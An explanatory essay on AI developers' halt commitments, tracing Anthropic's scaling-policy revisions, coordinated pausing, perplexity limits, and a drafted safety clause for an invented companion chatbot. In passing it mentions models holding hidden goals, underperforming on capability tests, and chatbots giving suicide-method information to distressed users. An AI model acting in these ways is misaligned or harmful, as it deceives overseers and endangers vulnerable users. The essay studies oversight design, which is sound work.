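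This restriction resembles an if-then commitment of the kind Karnofsky described, but Anthropic had not committed to it beforehand. Its scaling policy treated hacking as a risk to assess but set no level of hacking ability that required the company to hold a model back. Customers and competitors could not have predicted the restriction from the policy or worked out which safeguards would be enough to end it.

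Anthropic acted cautiously with Mythos Preview without having set a threshold. A rule written a year earlier might have fitted the model badly and kept it from the organizations that were using it to repair their software. But xAI had a written threshold for Grok Code Fast 1 and released the model anyway, and a threshold is of little use if the company that set it can also exempt itself.

Anthropic's decision was also easier than a withdrawal would have been, because the model had never been on general sale and no business had built products on it.

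## Keeping the commitment when competitors keep selling

A company that halts a product already on sale may lose its customers to a rival whose product is just as dangerous. Suppose a second company sells a heated blanket with the same faulty charger. Each company earns $10 million a year from its blankets. For every $1 million that either of them earns, fires cost each company $0.6 million, because people who hear about a fire stop buying other products from both. If one company halts, half of its customers switch to the other, which then earns $15 million. The results, in millions of dollars, are:

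| | The rival halts | The rival keeps selling |
|---|---|---|
| The company halts | Company 0, rival 0 | Company −9, rival +6 |
| The company keeps selling | Company +6, rival −9 | Company −2, rival −2 |

When both sell, for example, each earns 10 and loses 0.6 × 20 = 12. Both would be better off if they both halted. But the company does better by selling if the rival halts (6 instead of 0), and also if the rival sells (−2 instead of −9). The rival is in the same position, so both keep selling and each has a net loss of $2 million. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Halting alone would also stop only a quarter of the fires, because total earnings from the blankets would fall from 20 to 15.

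If the company promises to halt whatever happens, the rival can keep selling and earn 6. A promise to halt only if the rival halts too works better, because the rival then earns 0 by halting and −2 by selling. Each company must be able to see whether the other has stopped, and the rival must trust the promise, since the company could earn 6 by breaking it once the rival's blankets are off the shelves.

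An escape clause, which lets a company set its commitment aside in stated circumstances, can make the commitment more useful. But the clause has to be precise, or a rival cannot tell what it must do to keep the commitment in force.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the longest test of such a promise in AI. The first version defined levels of ability and the safeguards that each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from a research centre on AI governance, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in under three years:

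| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Original promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | More flexible testing, with up to six months between full assessments instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New thresholds for weapons and AI research, and no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrower protection against theft by insiders |
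| 3.0 | February 2026 | No unilateral promise to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research, and a statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More power for an oversight trust to demand outside review |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Another revision of the automated research threshold |

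Anthropic's original escape clause let it loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. The 2024 version was much easier to invoke. It applied if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little to the risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar clause since April 2025.

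Version 2.2 still contained a halt condition, a promise to "de-deploy the model" and offer a less capable one until the required safeguards were ready. Anthropic does not appear to have used it.

The policy did affect Anthropic's preparations for launch. On 22 May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards, although it had not established that the model needed them. But it had relaxed the standard for those safeguards eight days earlier, when version 2.2 of the policy stopped requiring them to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued, perhaps rightly, that few employees could steal a model and that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards.

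Something similar had happened in 2024, when Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and the tests in one area could not show that a model was a safe distance from the next level. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The new version of the policy allowed more time between tests and replaced the fixed safety margin with informal estimates. Outsiders know about the lapses only because Anthropic disclosed them, but the company that found the lapses also judged their risk and rewrote the rules.

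### What replaced the promise to pause

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate research, for instance, the company's own plan includes ambitious security projects and keeping records of all its critical development work. Its stricter recommendation for the industry is that a developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a powerful state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally.

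What it does promise depends on competitors. Appendix A of version 3.4, which was still the current version on 2 December 2026 according to Anthropic, describes three scenarios:

| Scenario | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
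| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

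None of the scenarios covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, though this may well be the most likely situation. The blanket company whose rival keeps selling is in this situation. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will therefore seldom have clear evidence of a safe lead, and one careless competitor is enough to release it from the second commitment.

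Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. But it decides for itself what counts as strong evidence or a significant lead, so a competitor cannot work out how to hold it to its commitment. The promise therefore loses much of the advantage of being conditional.

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would fit two years of growth into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

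Version 3.4 added that the threshold is not crossed if progress is much faster than it would have been without AI tools but the overall pace is steady or slowing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that in November 2026 METR, which now has staff working inside Anthropic as independent evaluators, found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If METR meant nearly twice as fast as without AI, its finding would not show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that month that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Even if the threshold were crossed, the company would have to pause only if one of the first two scenarios also applied.

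### Why Anthropic changed course

Anthropic said it dropped the promise because of a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely.

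The blanket table supports part of this argument, since halting alone prevented only a quarter of the fires. But the table leaves out any effect of the halt on the rival's later behaviour. A prominent company that stopped selling a dangerous product would give regulators and customers a reason to ask why its competitors had not.

Amodei thinks that Anthropic influences competitors more by continuing to compete than by dropping out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. He says those companies then became much more interested in the practices. He admits that this influence is strongest when Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) objects that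 the influence isn't worth the speedup if the industry's best practices are still inadequate.

Karnofsky's reason was that the threat of a pause put pressure on measurement. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but it wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Removing the pause makes it easier to admit that a model has crossed a threshold, but also makes the admission less useful, because it no longer triggers a pause. Anthropic could have kept the pause and had an outside body do the measuring, as the blanket company did with its count of burns.

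### The objections

The promise to pause was valuable only if people expected Anthropic to keep it once doing so became expensive. Anthropic withdrew it before it ever had to halt sales. Customers and governments now have reason to expect other AI companies' promises to change in the same way. The policy also lets revisions take effect on the day Anthropic publishes them, whereas Kydland and Prescott suggested a two-year delay for changes to a rule. However, a weaker promise that a company will keep is a better basis for planning than a strong one that it would abandon under pressure.

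On 18 November 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports that the signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop the unilateral pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and more than 1,000 people signed within a week. The number of signatures indicates how widely people distrust the company, but not how dangerous its models are.

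Other companies may also copy the change. Anthropic wanted them to copy its original policy, and GovAI notes that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A weaker policy could spread the same way. Meta removed the words "Do not release" from its framework two months after Anthropic's rewrite, though there is no evidence that it was following Anthropic.

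Anthropic now publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and grades its own progress towards them. It has said it will try not to lower a goal just because it cannot reach it. It also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but that review does not cover whether its decisions were right.

GovAI's overall assessment of version 3.0 was mixed. The new policy requires Anthropic to disclose more, and Anthropic might have broken its old promise the first time keeping it hurt the business. But before February 2026, critics could point to a rule that required Anthropic to withdraw an unsafe model. Now such a rule applies only if competitors behave well.

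### Pausing together

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a way for AI developers to avoid stopping alone. It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test the most capable models for dangerous abilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Developers study the dangerous ability and put safeguards in place.
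5. They resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

The third step changes the incentives. In the blanket example, the company that halts no longer loses 9, and both companies end up with 0. A developer that finds a danger in its own model also has less reason to hide it, because reporting it no longer means falling behind.

However, false alarms do more harm when one developer's test result can pause sales for everyone. If six developers each run one test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one needless pause is 1 − 0.95^6, or 26 percent. A shared scheme therefore needs a stricter standard of proof than a single company's, or a short first pause while an independent laboratory repeats the test.

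Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, or hire the same auditor and pause if any of its clients' models failed. A government could require them to pause by law. Public pressure is the easiest to arrange but gives a reluctant company little reason to comply. An agreement is firmer, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, an obstacle Alaga and Schuett recognized. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, likewise wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

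Each company must also be able to check that the others have stopped. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the access that employees have, much as some banking supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 without waiting for its rivals. Unless its competitors do the same, they can learn more about Anthropic than it can about them.

### Laws, fines and contracts

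A law can hold every seller to the same limit. The FAA's limits on engine shutdowns apply to all manufacturers, so none loses sales to a competitor with a laxer limit. California's SB 53 sets no such shared limit for AI, and the European Commission would have to act case by case.

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and controls on the pace of the most advanced development. He wants the law to set a minimum that US states could exceed. It would not cover foreign developers. He opposes stopping altogether, partly because he fears that authoritarian countries would build advanced AI first. His plan therefore also calls for an agreement with China, which would be harder to verify.

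A fine has to be large enough to change the decision. In the blanket example, selling is worth $6 million more than halting if the rival halts and $7 million more if the rival sells, so a fine above $7 million would make halting the better choice in both cases. The fine has to grow with the market. For a product that earns a thousand times as much, it would have to exceed $7 billion.

Companies could create the same incentive by contract. Each might deposit $8 million with an independent trustee, who would pay the money to people burned by the blankets if the company kept selling past the threshold. A company that signed alone would expect −9 instead of −2, so the contract should take effect only once its rival has also signed. The trustee would also need a clear numerical threshold, such as four burns per 100,000 blankets.

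Ordinary lawsuits can also make it expensive to keep selling. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they comply with safety laws. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability alone is not enough. A company may be unable to pay for a very large disaster, and compensation comes too late to prevent one.

### Published risk reports

Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has had to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and admit when a model poses a significant risk even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, must approve the report. In other cases, the chief executive and the officer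 in charge of the policy decide.

These rules make the "everyone else is doing it" argument harder to use quietly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also breaks its argument into claims that critics can dispute one by one. For instance, the report describes it as "very unlikely" that Anthropic's models have severe hidden goals that affect their behaviour everywhere, and only "somewhat likely" that the company's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they did.

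No finding in one of Anthropic's reports automatically halts anything. Outside review is compulsory only when a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information, or when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, which is a strong protection, but they get 30 days to comment, and the board may have made its decision by then. Published reports are most useful alongside a halt condition, because they give outsiders the evidence to check whether a company has met the condition.

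### A delay without a promise

In November 2026 Anthropic slowed down even though its policy no longer required it to. Amodei announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety and security work was not ready. The Straits Times reports that staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

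Anthropic's six-week delay is evidence that a company will sometimes slow down alone. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in such a close race, and the company had just sold shares to the public. But Anthropic kept selling its existing models, so it kept its current revenue, and it did not have to meet a published standard before resuming.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to help build better ones. Its chief executive, Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. If so, Anthropic was willing to wait less than a quarter of the time he recommended when acting alone. Amodei described the wait as an experiment and said it might get longer.

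### Proposals for a shared limit

OpenAI's leaders proposed a more general agreement the same month. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had called for industry-wide limits on AI development. Developers would commit not to cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone". On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes a series of steps, with safeguards required before each.

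The proposal resembles a halt condition with a restart condition, though it would stop the training of better models and leave existing ones on sale. Pachocki suggested that one of the measures be perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training (lower is better). A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among eight equally likely words.

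Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called perplexity an excellent research tool but thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of ability, largely because of reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic is concerned that a limit would push companies towards more of this training, which has its own safety problems. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better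 ways to train models.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under the limit. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52 percent as fast as the best models did overall, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 percent. If that also held for the leading companies, a year's progress would take about 1.9 years under the limit. Ivanov doubts it would hold exactly, since companies would put more effort into whatever the limit didn't restrict.

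Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game the measure. They point out that someone could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, and that it would predict ordinary text badly. But they consider a perplexity limit harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, which is what Anthropic's current policy relies on. They would support the limit as one part of a broader scheme.

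Such a scheme could also cap finished models' scores on capability tests. The cap would cover gains from reinforcement learning, but it would give companies a reason to make their models do badly on the tests.

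## A complete halt condition, drafted and tested

Tansy is an invented companion app whose chatbot plays the part of a friend. Suppose it has 20 million monthly users, the figure that *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) gives for the real app Character.ai. If 5 percent of them have one conversation a week while in distress, that makes a million such conversations a week. Tansy's maker, also invented, drafts this clause to protect those users:

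| Part | First draft |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Conversations containing a harmful reply, among 20,000 that a computer picks at random each week from those with distressed users |
| Threshold | 30 in any week |
| Source of the data | Clinicians who work for an outside review board, which the maker pays five years in advance |
| Decision-maker | The board's chair, who has two days to check the count and cannot waive the result. If she does nothing, the halt begins |
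| Action | Restrict the feature, then stop new sign-ups, then close the service |
| Restart condition | At most 12 harmful conversations in a new sample of 20,000, after a change to the chatbot |

The maker tolerates one harmful conversation in 1,000, so it expects 20 in each sample. The gap between 20 and 30 allows for chance.

The action follows a timetable:

| Time since the halt began | What the maker does |
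|---|---|
| 24 hours | Ends role-play and long chats for distressed users, who get a short message written by clinicians and a crisis line's number |
| 14 days | Stops new sign-ups |
| 60 days | Gives all users 30 days' notice, then closes Tansy |

The later steps apply only if Tansy has not yet met the restart condition. They are needed because the first step works only when the software recognizes distress. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the real mental-health app Ash, describes a user who referred to self-harm through a private code of shapes and colours, which the app's safety software missed.

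People who rely on Tansy would also lose its help if it closed. One Ash user wrote that her urge to cut herself had gone after a conversation that the auditors had counted as a failure. The maker must therefore fund a human-staffed counselling line for three months and let users download their conversations.

A chatbot still at the tolerated rate would meet the restart condition 4 percent of the time, while one at half that rate would meet it 79 percent of the time. The new sample comes from a limited reopening to 100,000 adult volunteers, who would produce 20,000 distressed conversations in about four weeks. The maker must change the chatbot before each attempt, because otherwise it could repeat the test until the chatbot passed by chance.

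### One bad week or two

At the tolerated rate, the chance of 30 or more harmful conversations in a week is about 2.2 percent. If weeks are independent, the first draft has a 68 percent chance (1 − 0.9782^52) of restricting an acceptable app at least once in a year. If the rate doubled, the draft would detect it in about 96 percent of weeks.

A second draft requires two such weeks in a row. This lowers the chance of a false halt to about 2.4 percent a year, and a doubled rate still triggers the halt in a given pair of weeks about 92 percent of the time. However, the halt comes a week later. With a million distressed conversations a week, a doubled rate means 2,000 harmful conversations during that week, 1,000 more than the maker had agreed to tolerate.

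Other rules do better:

| Halt begins after | False halt within a year | Doubled rate caught within one week | Within two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 in one week | 68% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 30 in each of two consecutive weeks | 2.4% | 0% | 92% |
| 37 in one week | 2.2% | 70% | 91% |
| 30 in each of two consecutive weeks, or 40 in one | 2.6% | 52% | 96% |

A week's count can be wrong because a new group of reviewers misread the instructions, and waiting for a second bad week gives the board time to notice. If chance were the only problem, a single-week threshold of 37 would be better. The clause should use the last rule, which keeps that protection and still acts at once on a very high count. However, that rule is slow to catch smaller changes, and if the harmful rate rose by half, it would take about five weeks on average to trigger a halt.

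### Whether clinicians agree on what is harmful

These calculations assume that the reviewers count correctly, but evidence suggests they may not when the question is broad. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight scales, such as empathy and the severity of potential harm. On each scale, real differences between replies accounted for only 9 to 30 percent of the variation in individual ratings. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among those the psychiatrists disagreed on most.

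Much of this disagreement was about principle. One psychiatrist gave 92 percent of replies a score of 2 out of 5 for respecting boundaries because the chatbots rarely reminded users that they were AI. Another thought suggesting professional help was enough. If Tansy's board replaced one of these psychiatrists with the other, the count could change a great deal even if the chatbot stayed the same.

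In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) got a similarly low figure of 31 percent when 27 clinicians judged how "concerning" replies were. Clinicians who worked with OpenAI agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

Narrower questions usually produce more agreement. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) gave six clinicians a form with 30 specific items. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), clinicians agreed on 89.4 percent of the specific items but only 75.3 percent of ratings of how severe a user's risk was. Graders in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* agreed 97.3 percent of the time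 on whether a reply directly answered a question about suicide.

Specific criteria don't guarantee agreement, though. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 22 of them, and agreement was only 0.55, largely because clinicians disagreed about when a criterion applied. The clinicians also had trouble telling a partial failure from a complete one.

The clause should therefore replace "harmful" with a short list of yes-or-no questions. Adapting the form that Bentley and colleagues used, reviewers would count a conversation if the chatbot did any of these things:

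- gave information about methods of suicide
- discouraged the user from seeking help from people
- gave no crisis contact after the user mentioned suicidal thoughts
- blamed or shamed the user for them

Reviewers must read whole conversations, since Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as conversations went on.

The list leaves out failing to ask whether a user is suicidal. Bentley and colleagues found this failure in 53 percent of ratings, so if the list included it, thousands of conversations could meet the definition every week. The Character.ai tests found harmful replies 35.7 percent of the time, but they used simulated users and a broader definition. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for Ash's maker, found that among 20,000 real conversations of all kinds, three were about self-harm and included no crisis resources. Tansy's maker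 would have to try its definition on real conversations for several weeks to know whether one in 1,000 was a sensible limit.

### Small errors in a count of rare events

High agreement between reviewers can also be misleading when harm is rare. If two reviewers each flagged 20 conversations as harmful, with no overlap, they would still agree on 99.8 percent of the sample.

Suppose each reviewer wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100. A single reviewer would add about 200 false cases to the 20 real ones. The clause can require three clinicians to read every conversation and count it only if at least two of them flag it. If their errors are independent, about six false cases remain. If each clinician also catches 80 percent of the real cases, they will together flag about 18 of the 20, for a total of 24.

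That is close to 20, but it raises the annual chance of a false halt under the two-week rule from 2.4 percent to about 55 percent. The psychiatrists' consistent differences suggest that real errors would not be independent, so voting would remove fewer of them. The board should measure these errors during the trial period and set the thresholds from the counts its reviewers produce.

Reading also takes a lot of time. At five minutes per conversation, reading the whole sample three times would take 5,000 hours a week, the work of 125 full-time clinicians. Stamatis and colleagues had a language model screen 20,000 conversations. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations that the model flagged but the app's own safety software had missed. They also checked a random 600 of the 20,000 without seeing how the model had classified them.

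Tansy's board could do something similar, but in tests by Bentley and colleagues, automated judges missed 15 to 23 percent of what clinicians considered highly harmful. If screening removed a fifth of the real cases, a doubled rate would produce 32 cases instead of 40. The two-week rule would then have only a 44 percent chance of detecting the doubling in a given pair of weeks, unless the board lowered the threshold to match.

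### If the reviewers drift

People often miss things they rarely see. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Radiologists missed a much higher share of these cancers during screening than when they read the same 100 scans in one batch. Tansy's reviewers would be looking for something even rarer than cancer is in normal screening.

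Drift can also go the other way. *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* found that as clear symptoms became less common, people began to count milder ones, though the effect was small. A safer chatbot's count could therefore look worse than it should.

Airports partly remedy this by projecting images of fake weapons into scans of real bags and retraining screeners who miss too many. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on students searching for a rare letter T among Ls. Students found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in known ones. The benefit depended on how often the known targets matched the real ones.

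The corrected clause requires the board to add 200 already classified conversations to each week's sample and leave them out of the count. Half contain one of the listed failures, with every type represented, and half are borderline but acceptable. If the reviewers miss more than 20 of the harmful conversations or flag more than five of the acceptable ones, a second panel rereads the sample within a week. If that panel fails the same test, the week is counted as having 30 harmful conversations, so the app cannot stay on sale indefinitely while the reviews are unreliable.

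Reviewers also retrain on a schedule. The protocol for *Multisite randomised controlled trial of trauma-focused cognitive behaviour therapy for psychosis* requires assessors to reach more than 80 percent agreement and to be rechecked every four to six months.

### If the company redefines harm

OpenAI has warned that its definitions and methods will change, so its later figures on distress may not be comparable with earlier ones. Such changes are reasonable in research, but a company facing a halt could make them to lower its count. The dispute over "confirmed resistance" in Bt corn showed how much can depend on a definition.

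The clause therefore includes the four questions and a set of marked examples. Any change needs the board's consent and takes effect six months later. Until then, reviewers count under both the old and new definitions, and the count under the old one determines whether sales halt.

The maker could also keep the definition and change who counts as distressed. Suppose it widened the selection so that half the sample came from users who were merely bored, and the chatbot almost never harmed them. A doubled rate among distressed users would then produce 20 cases instead of 40, which would look normal. The board should run the selection software itself and keep the version fixed. Each week, it should also read 1,000 of the conversations that the software did not select, to see what kinds of distress the software misses.

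Finally, the maker could train the chatbot to recite a crisis number whenever anyone sounds sad. One psychiatrist interviewed by Jafari and colleagues warned that a safe but cold reply may make someone close the chat and not try again. The clause can therefore require the board to investigate if the share of distressed users who leave right after a crisis message rises by half.

### If severe harm escapes the sample

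Suppose Tansy gives information about suicide methods in ten of its million distressed conversations each week. The sample covers one conversation in 50, so it has only an 18 percent chance of including any of the ten. Each case it did include would add one to a count that has to reach 30. A sample with no such cases would still be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with up to about 150 of them a week across the app.

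A larger sample would not help much, so the clause needs a separate trigger for single events. Families, hospitals, coroners and the maker's own staff can report a conversation directly to the board. If the chatbot gave information about suicide methods or encouraged a suicide, the maker restricts the feature within 24 hours while the board investigates how it happened. The trigger depends on what the chatbot wrote, because a death alone does not show that the app contributed.

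The board can also run simulated conversations every month to find rare failures before they reach anyone. Mock and colleagues ran 32,555 such conversations with 18 chatbots. When a simulated teenager kept pressing after a refusal, failures to respect limits on diagnosis, medication and drug use rose by about 10 to 12 percentage points. The board should include persistent simulated users in its tests and keep the scripts secret, as Vowels and colleagues do, so that the maker cannot train the chatbot to pass.

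The board must run the tests on the app that customers use. In the comparison of suicide-related replies, chatbots directly answered 80 percent of high-risk questions sent through developer APIs but 48 percent of those typed into the consumer apps.
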